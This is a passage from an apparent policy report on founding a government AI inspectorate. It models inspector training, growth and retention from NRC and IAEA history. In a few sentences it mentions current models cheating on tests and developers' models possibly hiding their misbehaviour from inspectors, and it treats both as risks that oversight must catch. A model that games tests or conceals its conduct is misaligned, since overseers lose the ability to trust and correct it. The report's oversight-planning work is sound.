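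| Recognising how current models cheat on tests | Perhaps a year | Developers fix some methods and new models find others |
| Checking that chips are genuine | A few years | New chips have different labels and security features |
| Applying the law | Until the law changes | Legislators amend it |
| Interviewing and taking complaints | A whole career | Mostly through lack of practice |

An inspectorate could avoid some waste by teaching law, interviewing and evidence handling first, and leaving particular tests until the last few weeks. It would also need more frequent refresher training than existing agencies do. With a four-month doubling time, task length would grow eightfold between annual courses and 512-fold over three years, the shortest of the FAA's usual intervals. A short course every few months, or whenever a developer starts using a much more capable model, would be more useful.

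### AI tools as aids to inspectors

Inspectors will probably need AI tools to review all the records. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people spending a minute on each would need about 49 working days. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details.

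An AI tool can help answer a question, as specialists without inspector qualifications do when they advise NRC inspectors. But a qualified inspector should take responsibility for the finding and read the original log entry behind every claim in the report.

Reading those entries would catch false alarms but not problems the tool had missed. To check for these, the inspector could add known problems to a copy of the logs and count how many the tool found. The inspector could also read a random sample of the records the tool had cleared. As with the fake chips, if a sample of 300 contains no missed problems, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared records contain one. But in a set of 100,000, there could still be hundreds of missed problems, and one of them might be serious.

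An inspector investigating whether a developer's models hide their misbehaviour would be unwise to rely on one of those models for the analysis. A rival's model might be a better choice, but the developer would object to sending its logs to the rival's computers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could run on the inspector's own machine at the site. It might be less capable, though, and the inspector would still have to test it.

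Checking documents is easier for AI. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the review of chip export documents, which mostly involves comparing names, quantities and destinations. A person can quickly check any mismatch the model finds. But companies can also use AI, for example to fake a live video of a data centre. To guard against this, an inspector working remotely could ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

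AI tools might also shorten training. An NRC apprentice writes up two to four practice problems, and an AI tool could supply dozens more, play the manager who disputes each one and comment on the trainee's drafts. There seems to be no published evidence yet of how much time this would save. It would help most where experienced mentors are scarce, but a mentor should still check some of the tool's comments, since a trainee may not recognise bad advice. Trainees should also analyse some logs by hand before they use a tool, or they may not notice its mistakes.

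## How fast a corps of AI inspectors could grow

A corps of 20 qualified AI inspectors could grow by training recruits to about 55 in four years if training took 24 months, or to about 190 if it took 12. These numbers come from a simple model with assumed inputs, and the higher one is probably unachievable. A government would also have to find the first 20 inspectors before anyone was qualified to train or certify them.

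### How the NRC and the IAEA started

The NRC's first resident inspectors already knew how to inspect, though they were new to working full-time at one plant. The agency and its predecessor had inspected commercial reactors from regional offices for about two decades. In its trial of resident inspection from 1974 to 1976, the NRC placed two inspectors where they could cover four sites between them, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). The NRC originally wanted every resident to have at least 18 months' experience at the agency and an above-average record.

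Even so, the NRC fell behind its plans. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) gives the figures for 1978 and 1979, and *Resident Program Report, Mid-September* (Greher, 1980) gives the last count.

| Date | Residents planned | Residents on site |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 1978 | 22 | 8 |
| End of September 1979 | 49 | 40 |
| End of November 1979 | No target | 57 |
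| Mid-September 1980 | 157 by the end of the month | 125 |

The first delay came from having to move people at short notice, because the money arrived only in July 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island then took staff away from the programme and led the NRC to plan for at least two resident inspectors at most plants.

To fill so many posts, the NRC split the job in two. Experienced regional inspectors became senior residents. The junior residents were mostly new hires from the Navy or nuclear companies, who went straight to a plant and did their NRC training there. They mainly watched defined activities, such as tests and maintenance, which took less training. Greher and colleagues estimated that most new inspectors needed 18 to 24 months to prepare for a senior post and up to 12 months for a junior one. In the second half of 1979, the NRC went from 7 instructors to 14.

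The number of residents tripled in a year, but this left other parts of the agency short of staff. The regional offices lost many of their best generalists, who were also next in line to become supervisors. The team responsible for checking the quality of inspections had filled only 10 of its 15 posts. In a letter about the programme, the NRC admitted that it had too many inspectors for each supervisor, because it had put most of its experienced people at the plants. Greher and colleagues thought the shortage might have been less serious if the agency had expanded more slowly or taken some staff from its licensing office.

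GAO warned the NRC against sending underqualified inspectors to plants. Resident inspectors bound for pressurized water reactors spent seven days on a simulator, while people training to operate a reactor normally spent two to three months. The simulator copied a Westinghouse reactor, even for inspectors whose plants had a different manufacturer. Some inspectors went to the plants where they were willing to live, because the regions had quotas to meet.

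The training problems may have lasted. In 1985 GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* found that many inspectors believed they had missed some mandatory training. The rapid expansion might not have caused this, but it probably made it worse.

The IAEA is a closer precedent for AI because it started without any inspectors. In 1959 its safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries, and there was nothing for them to inspect, according to Grumm's *IAEA safeguards*. The agency's first rules, in 1961, covered only reactors below a certain size. It carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. It had 40 inspectors in 1970, 120 in 1980 and 190 in 1986.

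The agency knew early on that it would need more people. Sharpe, one of its section chiefs, estimated in a 1969 article, *Nuclear Safeguards*, that it would need about 200 inspectors by 1973 if the Non-Proliferation Treaty was fully working by then. He expected recruitment to be difficult, partly because few countries had similar organisations to recruit from, and warned of a "considerable lag" while recruits trained.

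The big nuclear industries of western Europe and Japan came under the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1975 and 1976, when their governments joined. The IAEA had several years' notice, but recruitment and training still fell behind the work for a while. A new AI inspectorate might get much less warning.

### Choosing and certifying the first inspectors

A government could borrow its first inspectors from other agencies, an arrangement called secondment. The NRC lent one of its senior resident inspectors to Spain this way in 1980. Borrowed inspectors could start quickly and would already know how to collect evidence and write findings. But the lending agency would lose some of its best people, as the NRC's regional offices did, and might want them back just as they became useful.

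Another option is to appoint people based on their earlier work. Sharpe had worked on ammunition production, isotope separation and radiation safety in Britain before he joined the IAEA in 1964. Five years later he was in charge of safeguards in the Americas and Africa. The NRC's licensing office already does something similar. But the manager who approves an appointment needs to know what the job requires, and in a new field nobody knows this very well.

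Joint teams of AI experts and experienced inspectors from other fields seem the best choice. The NRC's resident programme worked similarly, because the agency recognised that nobody could be an expert in everything. The resident did the general inspections, and specialists from the regional office came to check subjects such as welding and radiation protection. The IAEA also used large teams early on. Sharpe led 18 people in inspecting a reprocessing plant in New York State when the whole safeguards department had 34 professional staff.

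In an AI inspection team, a former NRC inspector might lead the interviews while a machine-learning engineer reruns the developer's tests. Each could then train the other in the tasks they know and sign off on the other's work in them. This mostly solves the problem of who trains the first inspectors, because qualified people already exist for each half of the job.

But colleagues who certify each other might be too lenient. A panel from outside the inspectorate should examine the founders before they are certified, and each certificate should cover only the tasks its holder has demonstrated. It should also expire after a year or two, when the inspectorate would know more about what the job requires.

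The founders should start with easier inspections, as the IAEA did in Norway. They could count chips or compare the dates of safety tests with a developer's promises before trying to judge whether a model was hiding its behaviour. For its first eight sites, the NRC chose some plants with many problems and some with few, so that it would learn more. GAO thought the next inspectors should go to the worst performers first. An AI inspectorate might not have to choose which developers to inspect first, since 20 inspectors could cover six developers with about three people each.

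### A simple growth model

Once an inspectorate has some qualified staff, its growth depends on how many stay, how many trainees they can teach and how many of those trainees pass:

**Qualified staff in the next round = qualified staff now × (s + p × r)**

Here *s* is the share of qualified staff who stay until the end of the round, *r* is the number of trainees per qualified inspector, and *p* is the share of trainees who pass. A round lasts as long as the training.

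Suppose there are 20 qualified inspectors, each takes one trainee, 85% of trainees pass and 10% of qualified staff leave each year. All of these figures are assumptions. If training takes 12 months, 18 of the 20 inspectors remain after a year and 17 of their 20 trainees pass, making 35 inspectors. At the same rates, there are about 61 after two years, 107 after three and 188 after four.

With 24-month training, staff have two years to leave, so *s* falls to 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). The inspectorate has about 33 qualified inspectors after two years and 55 after four. The longer programme produces far fewer inspectors mainly because there is time for only two rounds in four years.

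The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the number of qualified inspectors after four years.

| Assumption changed | 12-month training | 24-month training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 55 |
| One trainee for every two inspectors | 62 | 31 |
| Two trainees for every inspector | 914 | 126 |
| 70% of trainees pass | 131 | 46 |
| 25% of qualified staff leave each year | 131 | 40 |

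The number of trainees per inspector matters most. One trainee per inspector is plausible, because in 1980 the NRC planned to put one junior resident with each senior resident at plants with one or two reactors, and two juniors at plants with three. But those seniors had help from a training centre and five regional offices. The model is probably less reliable at high values of *r*, such as the one that gives 914 inspectors in the table, because few inspectors could teach two beginners properly and still do their own work.

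Even 188 inspectors looks optimistic, because reaching that number in the model with 12-month training requires growth of 75% a year. The number of IAEA inspectors tripled between 1970 and 1980, growing about 12% a year, and at that rate 20 inspectors would become only 31 in four years. The agency's professional safeguards staff grew faster in the late 1960s, at about 25% a year, which would turn 20 people into 49. The NRC exceeded the 75% rate in 1980, but only because it could draw on its regional inspectors and on people whom the Navy and the nuclear industry had already trained.

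The IAEA might have grown faster with more money or more to inspect, so its history doesn't prove that rapid growth is impossible. Still, an inspectorate would have to recruit about 223 trainees in four years, including 107 in the last year, to reach 188 inspectors. The NRC, an agency of about 2,700 people, hired 281 people from outside in fiscal year 2023 and had hoped to hire 400, according to its Office of the Inspector General.

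A government may not need 188 inspectors. With six developers, 55 inspectors would allow about nine for each, and 188 about 31. The NRC has usually managed with two or three resident inspectors at a plant, plus visiting specialists. An AI inspectorate would probably want more because a developer's records are so large, but it could reasonably slow recruitment well before it had 30 people at every company.

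### The inspection time that mentors lose

An inspector who is training someone has less time to inspect. The NRC doesn't appear to publish how much time its mentors spend on each trainee, so the figure used here, 30% of the mentor's time or a day and a half a week, is an assumption. If each of the 20 founding inspectors took a trainee, together they would do as much inspection in the first year as 14 inspectors without trainees.

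The table adds up four years of inspection by qualified staff, using the number of staff at the start of each year. An inspector-year is the work one inspector could do in a year without any trainees.

| Policy | Inspector-years of inspection over four years | Qualified staff at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Train nobody | 69 | 13 |
| 24-month training | 69 | 55 |
| 12-month training | 156 | 188 |

With 24-month training, the inspectorate gets no more inspection from its qualified staff in four years than if it had trained nobody. If mentoring took half of an inspector's time, it would get less over those four years than with no training. The benefit comes after that, when it has 55 inspectors instead of 13. A government that wanted quick results might therefore cut training and then run short of inspectors a few years later.

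This slightly overstates the burden, because trainees can do some limited-scope work before they qualify. The NRC's junior residents were useful before they had finished training because they could watch pump tests. A trainee AI inspector could similarly check serial numbers or search logs for missing hours while a qualified colleague did harder tasks.

New inspectorates also lose time to clerical work and errands. In a survey, the first NRC residents reported spending 20 to 25% of their time on clerical work. They couldn't have their post delivered to the plant, because the NRC worried that the company might tamper with it, so some residents spent six to eight hours a week driving to a distant post office. An AI inspectorate should set up offices and secure computers and hire support staff before the founders arrive, or its most expensive people will be doing this work themselves.

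Dedicated instructors would let each inspector take on more trainees. Some instructors could come from universities or other inspectorates, since they would be teaching law, interviewing or computer security. But someone who can inspect an AI developer would still have to supervise the trainees' inspections, and in the first few years that would be one of the founding inspectors.

### Departures and pay

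The assumption that 10% of staff leave each year is close to the NRC's recent experience. The NRC lost 199 people, or 7.4% of its staff, in fiscal year 2023. In June 2025 it projected that 291 people, about 10.8%, would leave that fiscal year, and it had hired only 105 because of a hiring freeze. The choice between these rates makes little difference to the number of AI inspectors. With 12-month training, there would be 199 after four years at 7.4% and 184 at 10.8%.

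Departures then increased. More than 400 people left the NRC in 2025 and 63 joined, according to Greenwald (2026), who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear advocacy group. Those departures were at least 14% of a staff of about 2,800. In the model, losing inspectors at that rate would reduce their number from 188 to about 170. But many of those who left had been there for more than a decade, and the model treats every qualified inspector as an equally good teacher. An inspectorate that lost mostly mentors would grow more slowly than the model predicts.

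The NRC has struggled to replace its resident inspectors in calmer times too. In 1997 it reported that departures from the resident programme had risen for four years in a row and that it had more vacancies than its development programme could fill (NRC, 1997). Promotion can also remove mentors. By September 1980 the resident programme had lost about seven senior residents to promotion or other jobs, two of them in the same week.

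An AI inspectorate would probably lose people faster than the NRC because it would compete for staff mainly with the companies it inspected. These companies can pay far more than a government normally does, often partly in shares. They would also have a reason to hire inspectors in particular, because inspectors know what other inspectors look for.

Early departures do the most damage. If half of the 20 founders left in the first year, the inspectorate would end that year with 27 qualified people, eight fewer than expected. With 12-month training and no further problems, it would have about 43 fewer than expected after four years, because the founders who left would have trained people who then trained others. A government should therefore spend most of its retention money on the first cohort. The FAA's $25,000 incentive might be enough to keep a pilot, but probably not someone with an offer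 from an AI developer.

Limits on moving between the inspectorate and the companies could help retain inspectors but make them harder to recruit. If inspectors had to wait two years before working for a developer they had inspected, they would have less reason to please a future employer, and fewer would leave. But some good candidates would refuse the job because the ban would temporarily keep them out of the best-paid work in their field. The inspectorate could pay them for part of the waiting period, which would be expensive but cheaper than training replacements.

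Rules about previous employers should be narrower, since many good candidates will have worked for a developer. The NRC wouldn't assign a resident inspector to a plant run by a company that had recently employed them. An AI inspectorate could do the same, so a former OpenAI researcher who had sold any shares they held could inspect Anthropic or Google but not OpenAI.

Moving inspectors between companies would also protect their independence, and it should disrupt their lives less than it did at the NRC. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) warned that compulsory moves, then required at least every five years, might make experienced residents resign. Earlier moves had left residents with an average of $5,000 each in unreimbursed costs, and one lost as much as $14,000. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco,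 so an inspector could move from one to the other without selling a house.

### When the first inspections could happen

A joint team of experienced inspectors and AI experts could probably carry out a first limited-scope AI inspection four to nine months after its members started work. The inspectors would need a few months to learn the law and the developer's systems, while the AI experts learned to handle evidence. The NRC's trainees take about five and a half months to reach basic qualification, and they learn from existing procedures. The nine-month upper estimate allows for the procedures the joint team would have to write itself, and for a developer that disputes what the team may see.

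The founders would probably take 18 to 36 months to qualify fully. The lower end matches the quickest estimate for IAEA inspectors. The upper end is a year more than the NRC allows, because the founders would be designing the programme while they completed it. They would also need to see a range of real work, such as a large training run from start to finish and at least one serious incident, and these won't happen on schedule. Later recruits could be quicker, since they would have mentors and a settled list of tasks.

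These ranges are judgements, and the one for full qualification is especially uncertain because nobody has defined what a fully qualified AI inspector must be able to do. The table also adds hiring time, which runs from four and a half months at the NRC to about eleven months at the IAEA.

| Milestone | From the first day at work | From the opening of the vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| First limited-scope inspection | 4 to 9 months | About 9 to 20 months |
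| Full qualification of the founders | 18 to 36 months | About 23 to 47 months |

The growth model starts once the founders are qualified. If an inspectorate took on no trainees until then, it would reach 55 or 188 inspectors six to eight years after it advertised its first posts. It could save some of that time by letting founders train others in tasks they had already mastered.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development that might gain an "extra year or two". If a government advertised for inspectors on the day such a slowdown began, one year might be enough for a first limited-scope inspection, but only if hiring and training both went well. Two years should be enough for that inspection even at the slow end of the range. The first cohort would be fully qualified within two years only if almost nothing went wrong, and they would have no time to train a second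 cohort to full qualification.

The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, because he was asking for *extra* time. If models were going to become dangerous in two years without a slowdown, an extra year or two would give the inspectorate three or four years in total. That would probably be enough to qualify the founders, though not to build a large corps. A government could also gain time without a slowdown by starting to recruit now. If it hired the founders and wrote their procedures before a slowdown began, they could spend the extra year or two inspecting.
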